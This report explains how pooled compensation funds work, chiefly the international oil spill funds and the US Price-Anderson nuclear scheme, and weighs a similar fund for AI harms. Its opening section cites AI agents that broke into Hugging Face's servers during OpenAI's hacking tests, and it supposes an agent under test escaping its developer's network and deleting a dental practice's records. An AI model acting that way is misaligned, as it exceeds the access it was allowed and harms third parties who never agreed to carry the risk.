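# Pooled compensation funds that pay victims without first assigning blame

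## Why admitting an accident costs money, and what a pooled fund changes

A pooled compensation fund collects money from many firms in an industry, before or after an accident, and uses it to pay the victims, whichever firm had the accident. The two leading examples are the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which pay for oil spills from tankers, and the shared second layer of the Price-Anderson Act, which covers accidents at nuclear plants in the United States. Broadly, both exist so that people harmed by an accident don't have to wait for a court to decide who was careless. Researchers have proposed something similar for AI catastrophes. Such a fund might also make it cheaper for a company to admit that something has gone wrong, because the whole industry would share the cost.

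Under ordinary liability, admitting an accident can be expensive, because an operator that promptly reports an accident and explains how it happened also gives claimants evidence. In July 2026, for example, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI published an account of the test. In September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's account. LASST alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that should stop high-risk cyber activity, which an outsider would struggle to establish alone. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026)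 reports that LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Proof of what people knew is usually in a company's own records. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the suit doesn't show that silence would have kept the company out of court.

Hospitals have had this difficulty for much longer. Staff write incident reports so that the hospital can learn from mistakes, and patients' lawyers then ask for them. Bitterman, in *Incident Reports*, warned doctors that many of them wrongly think the law shields these reports from the other side, and cited a series of court decisions to the contrary. Paradies (2026), writing for a vendor of accident-investigation tools, described a Kentucky ruling in which the court refused to shield an incident report because state rules had required the hospital to write it.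 A duty to report can therefore produce evidence that a voluntary internal review would not.

It is harder to say how much silence this causes. A National Academies list of reasons near misses go unreported includes managers' fear of liability. But Schwartz (2018), who studied malpractice suits and patient safety, found that some people blame lawsuits for discouraging openness, others credit them with exposing errors, and neither side offers much evidence. The committee that wrote the National Academies' *To Err Is Human* (2000), a report on medical error, disagreed over whether to keep error reports out of litigation. Some members feared that outside access would discourage reporting, while others believed the public has a right to know.

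### What a victim has to prove

Suppose an AI agent under test gets out of its developer's network, enters a dental practice's booking system and deletes a month of appointments. The practice loses $20,000.

Under fault liability, which lawyers call negligence, the developer pays only if it took less care than it should have. The practice must prove its loss, prove that this agent caused it, and prove the carelessness. In *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability, Shavell (2005) explains that to judge care, a court must work out the right level, find out what the defendant actually did, and compare the two. The dentist would therefore need to learn which safeguards were running and what better ones would have cost, and most of that information is on the developer's machines. A California law called AB 316 makes one part of the case easier by stopping a defendant from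 escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the dentist must still prove the loss, its cause, and the carelessness.

Under strict liability, the practice only has to prove its loss and the cause, and the developer pays however careful it was. This helps the dentist a great deal, but it doesn't make admitting an accident less expensive for the developer, and it makes it more expensive for a careful one. A careful developer can admit that its agent did the damage and owe nothing under fault liability, whereas the same admission under strict liability more or less settles the case against it.

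Under a no-fault scheme, the dentist must still show a loss and its cause, but the money comes from a fund, so there is no need to find a defendant who can pay and whom a local court can reach. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines. Covax (the international vaccine-sharing scheme), the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up programmes that paid injured people without proof of fault, because claimants would otherwise have faced heavy burdens of proof, long litigation and, in countries with weak courts, a real chance of getting nothing.

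Even without having to prove fault, victims can lose a claim because they cannot prove what caused the harm, and with AI they often will. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public, so that the victim cannot tell whose mistake did the damage. A fund that covered all three could pay on proof that one of their systems was responsible, without making the victim identify which one, but its rules would have to expressly allow this.

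### When the firm cannot pay

Winning in court is worth little to a victim if the defendant cannot pay the damages. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that judgment-proof parties also have less incentive to prevent accidents. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage exactly like one that does $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way.

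How much a firm spends on safety depends on how much of the harm it must pay for. Let *x* be what the firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm. The expected total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*. A firm that must pay for all the harm has the same expected cost, so the level of care that is cheapest for the firm is also cheapest for society. But if the firm's assets *y* are smaller than *h*, its liability is limited to *y*, and a firm indifferent to risk will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead.

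Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. If an accident would cause $5 billion in losses, a $1 million safety measure that cut its probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would prevent $2.5 million in expected harm. But the company can lose no more than its $100 million in assets, so the measure would save it only $50,000 and the company would not adopt it. The company may also build a plant that should not be built. Fault liability gives somewhat better incentives than strict liability here, because a firm that meets the required standard of care owes nothing, so meeting that standard can be worth the cost even when the firm's assets are less than the harm.

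Such firms also won't buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on his victims. Shavell (2005) therefore examined compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements as remedies. Compulsory insurance gives a firm a reason to take precautions if the insurer can check them and set the premium accordingly, but otherwise it makes the firm less careful. Shavell's example of a precaution that insurers can't check is how well a utility trains the people who run its reactor.

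Whether frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are judgment-proof depends on the accident. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, took $20 billion as roughly the most insurance cover that any company can buy commercially in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). He thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could absorb a bill of that size and that many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. His assessment is out of date for Anthropic at least. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi read the company's October 2026 share-offering documents as showing about $131 billion on hand, but also about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power.

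A $20 billion judgment would probably not bankrupt a company in that position, but a catastrophe could cost far more. Anthropic told investors that no single insurer might have the capacity to cover one, and potentially not even "the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to a passage quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Trout put the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover everything else they insure. Actual cover for AI risks has been far smaller. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the *Financial Times*, put OpenAI's at about $300 million in 2025.

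A pool lets victims collect from other firms' assets when the firm that caused the accident can't pay in full. This can solve the compensation part of the judgment-proof problem. But a pool does not by itself give the firm at fault any more to lose, so unless the contribution rules address this, the firm may have no more reason to prevent accidents than before.

### Three choices that define a fund

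Funds pay faster mainly because claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but every fund's founders must still decide how strong the evidence of cause must be and which losses count. A month of patients' anxiety about their records, for example, is much harder to price than the dentist's cancelled appointments.

The fund also has to decide who pays in and how to calculate their contributions. It can charge every member a flat amount, or charge more to members who create more danger. Risk-based contributions are fairer and give members a reason to be careful, but only if someone can measure the danger, which is hard with a new technology.

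The same formula must also set when members pay. If they pay in advance, the money is available when an accident happens, even if the firm that caused it has collapsed. But the fund has to guess how much it will need, and firms tie up capital for an event that may never come. Members could instead owe a retrospective premium, due only after an accident. This costs little in quiet years, but its value depends on members being able to pay later. That is a concern in AI, since an accident bad enough to trigger the premium might also scare investors away from every company that owes it. Trout thought one or more AI disasters could cause an industry-wide bust.

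Finally, a fund has to decide whether causing the accident changes what a firm pays. It can make the responsible firm or its insurer pay the first part of the loss, called a retention, before the pool pays anything. It can also raise that firm's later contributions or try to recover the money from it. Insurers use similar devices, to which Trout adds monitoring, safety conditions on cover, and refusal to pay for gross negligence. Refusing to pay would be a poor fit for a victims' fund, because victims would lose their money over someone else's misconduct. A fund that wants to punish misconduct therefore has to do so after paying the victims.

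### Paying victims, encouraging disclosure, preventing accidents

Arguments for pooling often merge two claims, that it gets victims paid and that it encourages companies to disclose incidents to the authorities, the victims or other states. Payment depends on whether the fund has enough money and requires proof that victims can obtain. A company discloses an incident if it expects to lose less by speaking than by staying quiet, and damages are only one possible loss.

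Even if a fund had fully compensated Hugging Face, LASST's suit against OpenAI would stand. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit, and LASST asked for no damages. It wants an injunction, a court order that would bar OpenAI from accessing computers without authorisation. Florida's attorney general, as Lotz also reported, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing its technology further for now, and a compensation fund would not resolve that request either. A fund also would not cover fines, criminal inquiries or lost customers.

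Pooling may weaken prevention, because developers have less incentive to take care when others bear part of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose ten developers each pay the first $500 million of any harm they cause, called the retention, and all ten split the rest equally. If one of them causes $5 billion of harm, it pays its retention plus a tenth of the remaining $4.5 billion. That comes to $950 million, or 19 per cent of the damage, and the other nine pay $450 million each.

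How much this matters depends on what the firm would have paid without the pool. A developer with $100 billion would have owed the full $5 billion, so the pool removes four-fifths of its financial incentive to avoid the accident. A developer with $1 billion would have paid $1 billion and gone bankrupt. The pool takes nearly as much from it, and the victims receive five times what they would have received otherwise. Even in this case, the comparison makes the pool look slightly better than it is, because bankruptcy would also have cost the firm its future profits, which it may now keep.

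In Tran's reading, scholars mostly accept no-fault payment for AI harms but disagree about a government backstop, a state promise to cover losses above what insurers and industry can pay. A backstop lets companies keep the profits while taxpayers cover the worst losses. If the companies pool their own money instead, the industry pays for the harm, though careful firms may still end up paying for careless ones.

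A fund that pays victims without first assigning blame may still have a right of recourse, a claim against the party at fault to recover what it has paid out. Regulators and prosecutors also keep whatever powers they had before. The dental practice might have its $20,000 within weeks, but the fund could then spend two years in court arguing with the developer over which safeguards should have been running, with the developer's own incident report in evidence.

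## How the international oil spill funds pay claims and raise money

In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, which fouled beaches in England and France. The ship flew the Liberian flag and belonged to a company in Bermuda. Britain was able to serve its writ only when a sister ship stopped at Singapore for supplies, and the British and French governments eventually settled for £3 million. No treaty then set out whom a coastal state could sue for oil damage, in which court, or for how much.

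The industry set up compensation schemes before governments did. In 1969 tanker owners signed TOVALOP (the Tanker Owners Voluntary Agreement concerning Liability for Oil Pollution), under which they reimbursed governments for clean-up. In 1971 oil companies set up CRISTAL (the Contract Regarding a Supplement to Tanker Liability for Oil Pollution), which paid further compensation with money from cargo owners. Governments then divided the costs in much the same way by treaty. The Civil Liability Convention of 1969 made the shipowner liable up to a limit, and the Fund Convention of 1971 created a fund for losses above that limit, financed by companies that receive oil. Two protocols of 1992 raised the limits and produced the treaties in force today. A protocol of 2003 added an optional third layer of compensation, after the *Erika* and *Prestige* spills had shown that the money could run out.

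Governments run the international oil spill funds, and oil companies pay for them. Since 1978 the funds have dealt with more than 150 incidents and paid £823 million in compensation, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report*.

### The three layers

The shipowner pays first, and its liability is strict. The owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must also hold insurance, and victims can claim directly against the insurer. In exchange, the owner's liability has a cap, which depends on the ship's gross tonnage (a measure of its internal volume, not its weight). The amounts are in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, each worth slightly more than a pound. For a ship of up to 5,000 tons the cap is 4.51 million SDR. For a larger ship of *T* tons it is

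*4,510,000 + 631 × (T − 5,000)*

until it reaches a maximum of 89.77 million SDR at 140,000 tons. An owner loses this protection only if it caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result.

The owner's layer works like the retention described earlier, but a small ship can do damage far out of proportion to its tonnage. A 500-ton coastal tanker can ruin a season's fishing for tens of thousands of people, yet its owner's liability is capped at 4.51 million SDR.

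The 1992 Fund provides the second layer. It pays until victims have received a total of 203 million SDR for one incident, including what the owner has paid. The IOPC Funds' *Financial Statements for the year ending 31 December 2024* gives the limit as about £211 million. The 1992 Fund also pays when the owner and its insurer can't meet their share, or when the owner has a defence that the Fund lacks. For example, if an exceptional natural disaster or a saboteur caused the whole spill, the owner owes nothing and the 1992 Fund also pays the part the owner would otherwise have paid.

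The Supplementary Fund is the third layer, and raises the total to 750 million SDR, or roughly $1 billion, for damage in the states that have joined it. It had dealt with no incidents by the end of 2025, and IOPC Funds (2026) reported no known incidents involving it as of 25 February 2026.

The 1992 Fund has 123 member states and the Supplementary Fund has 34. Both counts include the Solomon Islands, whose membership starts on 27 November 2026. The United States attends only as an observer and has its own domestic fund. China has joined the 1992 Fund only for Hong Kong. Eligibility depends on where the damage happened, so a fisherman in a member state can claim for oil from a tanker registered in any country.

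### What a claimant has to show

The Funds pay only for damage in a member state caused by persistent oil from a tanker. Persistent oils, such as crude and heavy fuel oil, don't evaporate as quickly as petrol. The claimant must prove that the contamination caused an actual loss and show how much was lost. Anyone claiming for clean-up or other preventive work must show that the work and its cost were reasonable, which the Funds judge by what was known at the time. A government may not be reimbursed for boats it sent out just to satisfy voters.

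The causal test is hardest to meet for people whose property the oil never touched. A fisherman with oiled nets can claim for the nets and for the fishing he lost while he replaced them. A fisherman whose nets stayed clean can also claim for lost income if the oil closed the bay to fishing and the link between the contamination and his loss is close enough. The Funds' Claims Manual lists what assessors consider: how near the business was to the oil, how far it depended on the affected coast, whether it had other sources of income, and whether it was an integral part of the local economy. A hotel on the beach will usually meet the test, but a laundry in the next city that washes the hotel's sheets probably won't.

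The Funds cover damage to nature itself more narrowly. They pay for reasonable measures to restore the environment and for lost profits, but they reject claims that use a formula to price each dead bird or cubic metre of polluted water. This makes claims easier to assess but leaves some real harm uncompensated.

The 1992 Fund doesn't pay for spills caused by war or insurrection, or for oil from warships and other state ships on non-commercial service. It can also reduce or refuse payment to a claimant whose own negligence contributed to the damage, except when the claim is for preventive measures.

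Disputes over whether the 1992 Fund covers a spill can end up in court. In June 2018 the *Bow Jubail*, a ship that could carry either oil or chemicals, struck a jetty in Rotterdam and spilled about 217 tonnes of fuel oil. It counted as an oil tanker, which made the Fund available to victims, only if residues of an earlier oil cargo were still on board. Otherwise a separate treaty on ships' fuel applied. The crew had washed the tanks and recorded the work, but the Dutch courts found that the owner had failed to prove that no residues remained. Victims waited years while lawyers argued over the ship's status. Seven and a half years after the accident, the Fund's experts had assessed 20 of the 44 claims before them, and 19 had been paid.

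To try to prevent a repeat, the Funds' member states agreed in November 2025 that "residues" means remnants in a quantity that poses a "material pollution risk" (IOPC Funds, *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions*, 2025). They also agreed that a properly completed tank-cleaning log, countersigned by the ship's master, will count as initial evidence that a ship is free of residues.

### Deadlines, partial payments and unknown ships

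Claimants lose their right to compensation unless they settle, sue the Fund, or formally notify it of a suit against the owner within three years of the damage and no later than six years after the incident. Submitting a claim form doesn't extend either deadline.

Total compensation is capped, but the Funds don't know how much people will claim until long after the first claimants need money. If they paid early claimants in full, there might be nothing left for later ones. When total claims may exceed the limit, the Fund therefore pays everyone the same fraction of their assessed loss, and raises the fraction once it knows more. After the *Prestige* spill of 2002, it began at 15 per cent, so a fisherman with an agreed loss of €10,000 would at first have received €1,500 from the Fund.

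Tankers sometimes discharge oil and sail on before anyone notices. The 1992 Fund still pays if the claimant can prove that the oil came from a tanker, even if no one knows which one. The proof usually depends on chemical analysis, since crude oil on a beach far from any pipeline or well almost certainly came from a passing tanker. In February 2021 tar came ashore along most of Israel's coast, and the Fund treated it as a spill from an unknown ship. By the end of 2025 it had paid £2.3 million in compensation. Under ordinary liability these victims would have had no one to sue. The rule is the closest working model for the AI cases described earlier, where nobody can tell whose system did the damage.

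### Who pays the levy

The money comes from companies that receive oil. Any company or public body must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil in a member state in a calendar year, after transport by sea. That is a small amount for a refiner. The IOPC Funds count oil each time it enters a tank on shore, so the same cargo can count twice if a company unloads it at one port and then ships it to another. A transfer from one ship to another doesn't count. In 2025 the Funds invoiced 261 contributors for more than £62 million.

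Two kinds of account hold the money. The General Fund pays for the staff and for the first 4 million SDR of each incident. Contributors pay into it according to how much oil they received in the previous year, and it keeps a reserve, set at £19 million for 2026, so that cash is available when a spill happens. When an incident costs more than 4 million SDR, the Fund opens a Major Claims Fund for that spill alone and bills contributors for it, usually over several years. These bills are a retrospective premium, charged only after a spill.

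Each company's bill for a Major Claims Fund depends on how much oil it received in the year before the spill, so it can't reduce its share by importing less afterward. It must still pay if its country later leaves the convention, because the levy covers every state that was a member on the day of the spill. The Funds return any money left over. After the *Nakhodka* spill of 1997, contributors paid in £78 million and later got £38.3 million back.

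In ordinary years the levy is very small. For payment by March 2026, the member states approved levies of £8 million for the General Fund, or about half a penny per tonne, and £26.5 million for three spills. But the bills are hard to predict. Contributors paid nothing into the General Fund for 2020 and £12.2 million for 2021.

The IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* lists Indian companies as the largest receivers of oil, with 17.27 per cent of the reported total. Japan follows with 9.95 per cent, South Korea with 9.83, Italy with 6.94 and the Netherlands with 6.30. India's share of the latest General Fund levy comes to about £1.36 million. The companies owe this money directly, and a government owes it only if it has volunteered to. At the November 2025 sessions, India proposed a conference to revise or amend the Fund Convention.

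In 2024, 38 member states received no contributing oil, so they have nothing to pay on that year's figures but are still fully covered. The Supplementary Fund, by contrast, charges every member state as if it had received at least a million tonnes, and the government pays for any shortfall. By the IOPC Funds' count, ten states received less than that amount in 2024.

### A loss of 300 million SDR

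Suppose a tanker of 50,000 gross tons breaks up off the coast of France and does 300 million SDR of damage. France belongs to both funds. The owner's cap is 4.51 million SDR plus 631 for each of the 45,000 tons above 5,000, which comes to 32.9 million. The 1992 Fund then pays until the total reaches 203 million, and the Supplementary Fund pays the rest.

| Layer | Who provides the money | Total available up to this layer (SDR) | Payment (SDR) |
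|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner's insurer | 32.9 million | 32.9 million |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in 1992 Fund states | 203 million | 170.1 million |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in Supplementary Fund states | 750 million | 97.0 million |

If the same ship had broken up off a country that belongs only to the 1992 Fund, the last 97 million SDR would not be available, and each claimant would receive at most 67.7 per cent of their agreed loss.

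On the 2024 figures, and ignoring the slightly different base year for the General Fund's part, Japanese companies would pay 9.95 per cent of the second layer's 170.1 million SDR, or 16.9 million. Japan is the largest contributor to the Supplementary Fund, so they would also pay 15.95 per cent of the third layer's 97 million, or 15.5 million. Their total of 32.4 million SDR is nearly as much as the shipowner pays, even though the spill is on the other side of the world. India's companies would pay 29.4 million towards the second layer and nothing towards the third, which India hasn't joined.

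A Japanese refinery that received 10 million tonnes of oil would owe about 2.3 million SDR. It would owe the same amount whether it had chartered the tanker itself, knowing that the ship was old and badly maintained, or had spent extra for years to hire only the best ships. The levy is a flat rate per tonne, so it rises with the volume of oil a company receives, which is a rough guide to how much danger its business creates. No receiver's share depends on who caused the spill.

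### How shipowners came to pay more

Oil companies objected to this arrangement because owners' liability caps are low for small ships, so when a small tanker did a lot of damage, the receivers paid most of the compensation. Shipowners and their insurers responded with two voluntary agreements in 2006. Victims don't need to know about the agreements, because the funds pay claims as before and the shipowner's side then reimburses the funds for part of the money.

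The Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA) covers tankers of up to 29,548 gross tons whose insurers belong to the International Group, an association of shipowners' mutual insurers. It raises the owner's contribution to 20 million SDR, even if the legal cap is lower. The tonnage limit is the point at which the formula above gives almost exactly 20 million SDR, so the agreement would not raise the contribution for larger ships. The *Bow Jubail*, at 23,196 tons, had a legal cap of about 16 million SDR. This was about 4 million SDR below the STOPIA amount, and in 2024 the 1992 Fund recovered £4.0 million from the ship's insurer.

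Under the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA), which applies to the third layer, the owner repays half of what the Supplementary Fund pays out. In the French example, this returns 48.5 million SDR to the receivers. The owner's side pays a total of 81.4 million, or 27 per cent of the damage, and Japan's bill falls from 32.4 million to about 24.7 million.

Both agreements include a review every ten years. If either shipowners or oil receivers have borne more than 60 per cent of the total cost of claims, the parties are supposed to correct the balance. The 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86 per cent, probably because most spills are small enough for the owner's insurer to cover alone. Receivers pay most of the cost of a catastrophic spill. The parties took no action after the review because claims from the large *Hebei Spirit* spill of 2007 were still open. The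 next review covers the ten years to February 2026, and the insurers planned a joint paper with the Funds for this year's regular sessions, which start in the week of 19 October.

### The *Princess Empress*

On 28 February 2023, the *Princess Empress*, a Philippine tanker of 508 gross tons, sank off the province of Oriental Mindoro after its engine failed. IOPC Funds (2026) put the owner's legal limit at 4.51 million SDR, the minimum. STOPIA raised the maximum contribution from the owner's side to 20 million SDR.

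The 1992 Fund and the insurer, the Shipowners' Club, opened a claims office in the province the following month. By the end of 2025 it had registered 40,842 claims totalling about 4.02 billion pesos, or roughly £42 million. Most came from people in the fishing industry. The average claim was about 98,000 pesos, or around £1,000, though some large government claims raise that figure. Very few of these people could have afforded to sue a shipowner, and the owner of a 508-ton ship could not have paid them all.

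By the same date, 36,873 claims had received a payment and 3,503 had been unsuccessful. The 1992 Fund had itself paid 2.42 billion pesos (£25.4 million) in compensation and spent another £2.5 million on experts, offices and other claims-handling costs. That is about ten pence for each pound of compensation, which seems modest for so many small claims. To raise the money, the Fund levied £25 million from contributors in three instalments. Almost all of this came from abroad, because companies in the Philippines receive only about 0.5% of all contributing oil.

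The payments took years. The Fund paid £9.2 million of the £25.4 million in 2025, the third year after the sinking. Some of the largest claims had still not been filed that September, when the Fund's director flew to the Philippines to urge people to file before the deadline of 28 February 2026. Assessors also had to work out how much tens of thousands of people would have caught if the ship had not sunk.

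The Funds are now repeating the process for the *Terranova*, another small tanker, which capsized in Manila Bay in July 2024. The claims offices had collected 41,516 claims by the end of 2025. Many small-scale fishers have no financial accounts, so experts estimated their losses from field studies of the local fisheries. The Fund expected the first payments based on these estimates in early 2026.

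### Tankers without insurance

The system assumes that the shipowner's layer of compensation exists. In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached Bonaire. The barge had no insurer, and nobody has established who owned it or which flag it sailed under. Authorities in Angola detained the tug that had been towing it, but the tug escaped in November 2024 and has not been recaptured.

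The 1992 Fund opened an office in Trinidad within four months of the spill. By the end of 2025 it had received 357 claims worth $48.5 million and paid about £4.9 million. Trinidad and Tobago is one of the 38 states whose companies received no contributing oil in 2024. Oil receivers in other states are paying the full cost of the spill, because no one can find the ship's owner, no insurer is covering the first share, and there is no reimbursement under STOPIA.

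A spill like this from a large tanker would be much more expensive for the oil receivers. If the 50,000-ton ship in the French example had no insurance and an untraceable owner, the receivers would lose the owner's 32.9 million SDR and the 48.5 million that TOPIA returns. Their bill would rise from 218.6 million to the full 300 million, an increase of 37 per cent. French victims would receive the same amount either way.

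Such ships have become more common since 2022, as sanctions on Russian and Iranian oil have pushed trade towards a "shadow fleet" of older tankers with questionable documents. The Funds' director has repeatedly warned member states about them, most recently in the IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026). At the November 2025 sessions, many delegations shared his concern, while Russia blamed the sanctions. Several governments have tightened their ship registration rules, and one large flag state now refuses to register oil tankers more than 15 years old.

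Even a certificate of insurance may be unreliable. Türkiye described a case in which it could not confirm a ship's cover, and proposed that states share lists of reliable insurers. Some delegations agreed. Others worried that a public list would go out of date, create legal liability, or make unreliable insurers look respectable, because some states would add insurers that others distrust. The members mostly preferred to leave the matter to the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping.

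### Missing reports

The Funds rely on each government to report which companies received oil and how much, and they can't bill companies they don't know about. At the end of 2025, 30 members or territories had reports outstanding, and the Dominican Republic's went back 26 years. When a country fails to report, its companies don't pay the levy, and other contributors pay slightly more per tonne.

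So far the loss looks small. For the latest General Fund levy, the Funds added their own estimates for countries missing from the data, which raised the total by 1.4 per cent. Contributors have paid 99.58 per cent of everything the 1992 Fund has billed. Some of the rest is unpaid for reasons other than reluctance. Iran told the November 2025 sessions that it had tried several times to pay, but that banks would not handle the transfer because of sanctions. The Fund has stopped charging interest on the debt, and Iran has suggested paying through the United Nations Development Programme.

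The Funds have two main ways to press a government that doesn't report. Since 2023 the director has been able to invoice companies based on estimates, which gives them a reason to demand accurate figures. And if a state's reports or its companies' payments are two or more years behind, the 1992 Fund assesses that government's own claims after a spill but doesn't pay them until the state has fixed the problem. This applied to 16 states at the end of 2025, including Russia, where two tankers, the *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, were involved in spills in 2024. Private claimants, such as fishermen, are exempt.

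In November 2025, one delegation repeated its objection that the conventions contain no power to defer a valid claim, and another warned against penalties that would slow compensation for developing countries and small islands. But the majority strengthened the rules, and member states can now also decide, case by case, what to do when a government's failure to report has cost the Funds money.

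## How US nuclear operators share the cost of an accident

The Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all large US nuclear reactors to share the cost if one reactor has a serious accident. Nuclear operators therefore pay for accidents at plants much like their own, whereas companies that pay into the oil spill funds mostly pay for accidents on other people's ships. This gives each nuclear operator a reason to care how the others run their plants.

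Congress passed the Act in September 1957 because it wanted private companies to build reactors, and they couldn't buy enough insurance. Insurers could offer $60 million of cover, and a severe accident might cost many times that. Power companies and equipment suppliers said they would probably stay out of the industry unless Congress limited their liability. A draft report to Congress sets out this history. Hanson (2021) approved the draft in *Response Sheet* as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors.

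The original law capped liability for one accident at $560 million. Insurers would pay the first $60 million and the federal government the other $500 million, so taxpayers guaranteed almost nine-tenths of the money.

In 1975 Congress began shifting the cost of accidents from taxpayers to the industry by requiring the operator of each large reactor to pay up to $5 million after a serious accident at any of them. The liability ceiling stayed at $560 million, so each new reactor reduced the government's share. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. The operators' $400 million and the $160 million of private insurance then available covered the full $560 million, so the federal share for large reactors fell to zero. Congress raised the operators' maximum to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005, and it has since risen with inflation.

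The NRC's authority to cover new reactors expires periodically. The draft that Hanson approved recommended a ten-year extension, so that Congress could soon reconsider the law as old reactors closed and new designs appeared. Congress instead extended the authority by 40 years, to the end of 2065, in the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of March 2024.

### What each reactor owes

The owner of a nuclear plant must first buy $500 million of private liability insurance for the site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells all of it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* put the average premium in 2025 at about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. This insurance is the plant's retention, the layer that pays before other operators contribute.

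If the damage exceeds $500 million, the second layer pays the excess, and each large reactor's owner owes an equal share as a retrospective premium, up to about $158 million per reactor. In July 2025 the scheme covered 95 reactors, including a closed one at San Onofre in California. Their owners could together owe $15.0 billion. If claims and legal costs still exceed the money available, each owner can owe a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, or $7.9 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) put the total from all these sources at about $16.3 billion, which is the most the industry can owe for one accident.

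The NRC describes the second layer as containing about $15 billion, but nobody has collected that money. After an accident, operators could spread their payments over years, with an annual limit of $24.7 million per reactor. The whole industry would therefore pay at most about $2.3 billion a year, and a full premium would take seven annual instalments. The limit protects operators from a sudden bill but could delay payments to victims.

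OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210* sets out how the statute avoids the delay. If claims in one year exceed what operators can owe that year, the NRC must ask Congress to advance the money or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury. Operators' later premiums repay the advance with interest. The NRC can also guarantee the payments of an operator that runs short of money. In return, it can take a claim on the plant and its revenues and require the operator to agree in advance to automatic revocation of its licence.

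The NRC has repeatedly examined operators' accounts to see whether they could pay the premium. The draft report found that the companies it studied could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year. Smaller companies and owners of several reactors might have trouble paying more. The current limit is near the bottom of that range, but the accounts came from ordinary years. After a major accident, regulators might shut similar reactors for months, and their owners would owe the premium while selling less electricity.

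### A $5 billion accident

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $5 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurers pay $500 million, which leaves $4.5 billion for the second layer. The owners of 95 reactors split that amount, at about $47.4 million per reactor. They would pay $24.7 million per reactor in the first year and the remaining $22.7 million in the second.

The operator that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else. If it owns only the damaged reactor, it pays $47.4 million, or just under 1 per cent of the damage. A company that owns ten reactors elsewhere, all working properly, pays $474 million.

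| Damage to the public | Private insurance pays | Second layer pays | Bill per reactor | Left for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | $47.4 million | Nothing |
| $56.8 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion | $165.9 million | $40.5 billion |

The contribution is the same regardless of a reactor's age, its safety record, or how many people live nearby. The operator at fault also bears other losses, because the Act doesn't cover damage to the plant itself. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania took about 12 years and cost about $973 million. The NRC now requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance for such cleanups.

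The Act counts a group of small reactors on one site as a single reactor if each can generate between 100 and 300 megawatts of electricity and the group generates no more than 1,300. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the operator of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, compared with $995.6 million for a plant with six large reactors.

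Reactors below 100 megawatts don't join the second layer. Their owners buy up to $74 million of private insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and the local population. The federal government then covers further damage until the total reaches $560 million, under a backstop that dates from 1957. NuScale, a developer of the newest type of reactor, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Such a plant could generate 462 megawatts without contributing to the pool, and taxpayers could owe as much as $486 million after an accident there.

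### What happens above the ceiling

Operators owe nothing more under the Act once damage passes the ceiling. Congress has committed itself to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public". Within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the ceiling, the President must send Congress an estimate of the shortfall, possible sources of money, and at least one compensation plan. Special rules limit delay in the Senate. A committee would have 20 days before any supporter of the plan could move to bring it to the full Senate, which could debate it for no more than ten hours.

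The Act commits Congress only to consider paying for damage above $16.3 billion. It doesn't say where the money would come from, and Congress could vote down a compensation plan. Congress could also raise the money through a new tax on reactor owners, which the Act expressly leaves open. After a $50 billion accident, victims could therefore count on $16.3 billion in total, and the other $33.7 billion would depend on Congress.

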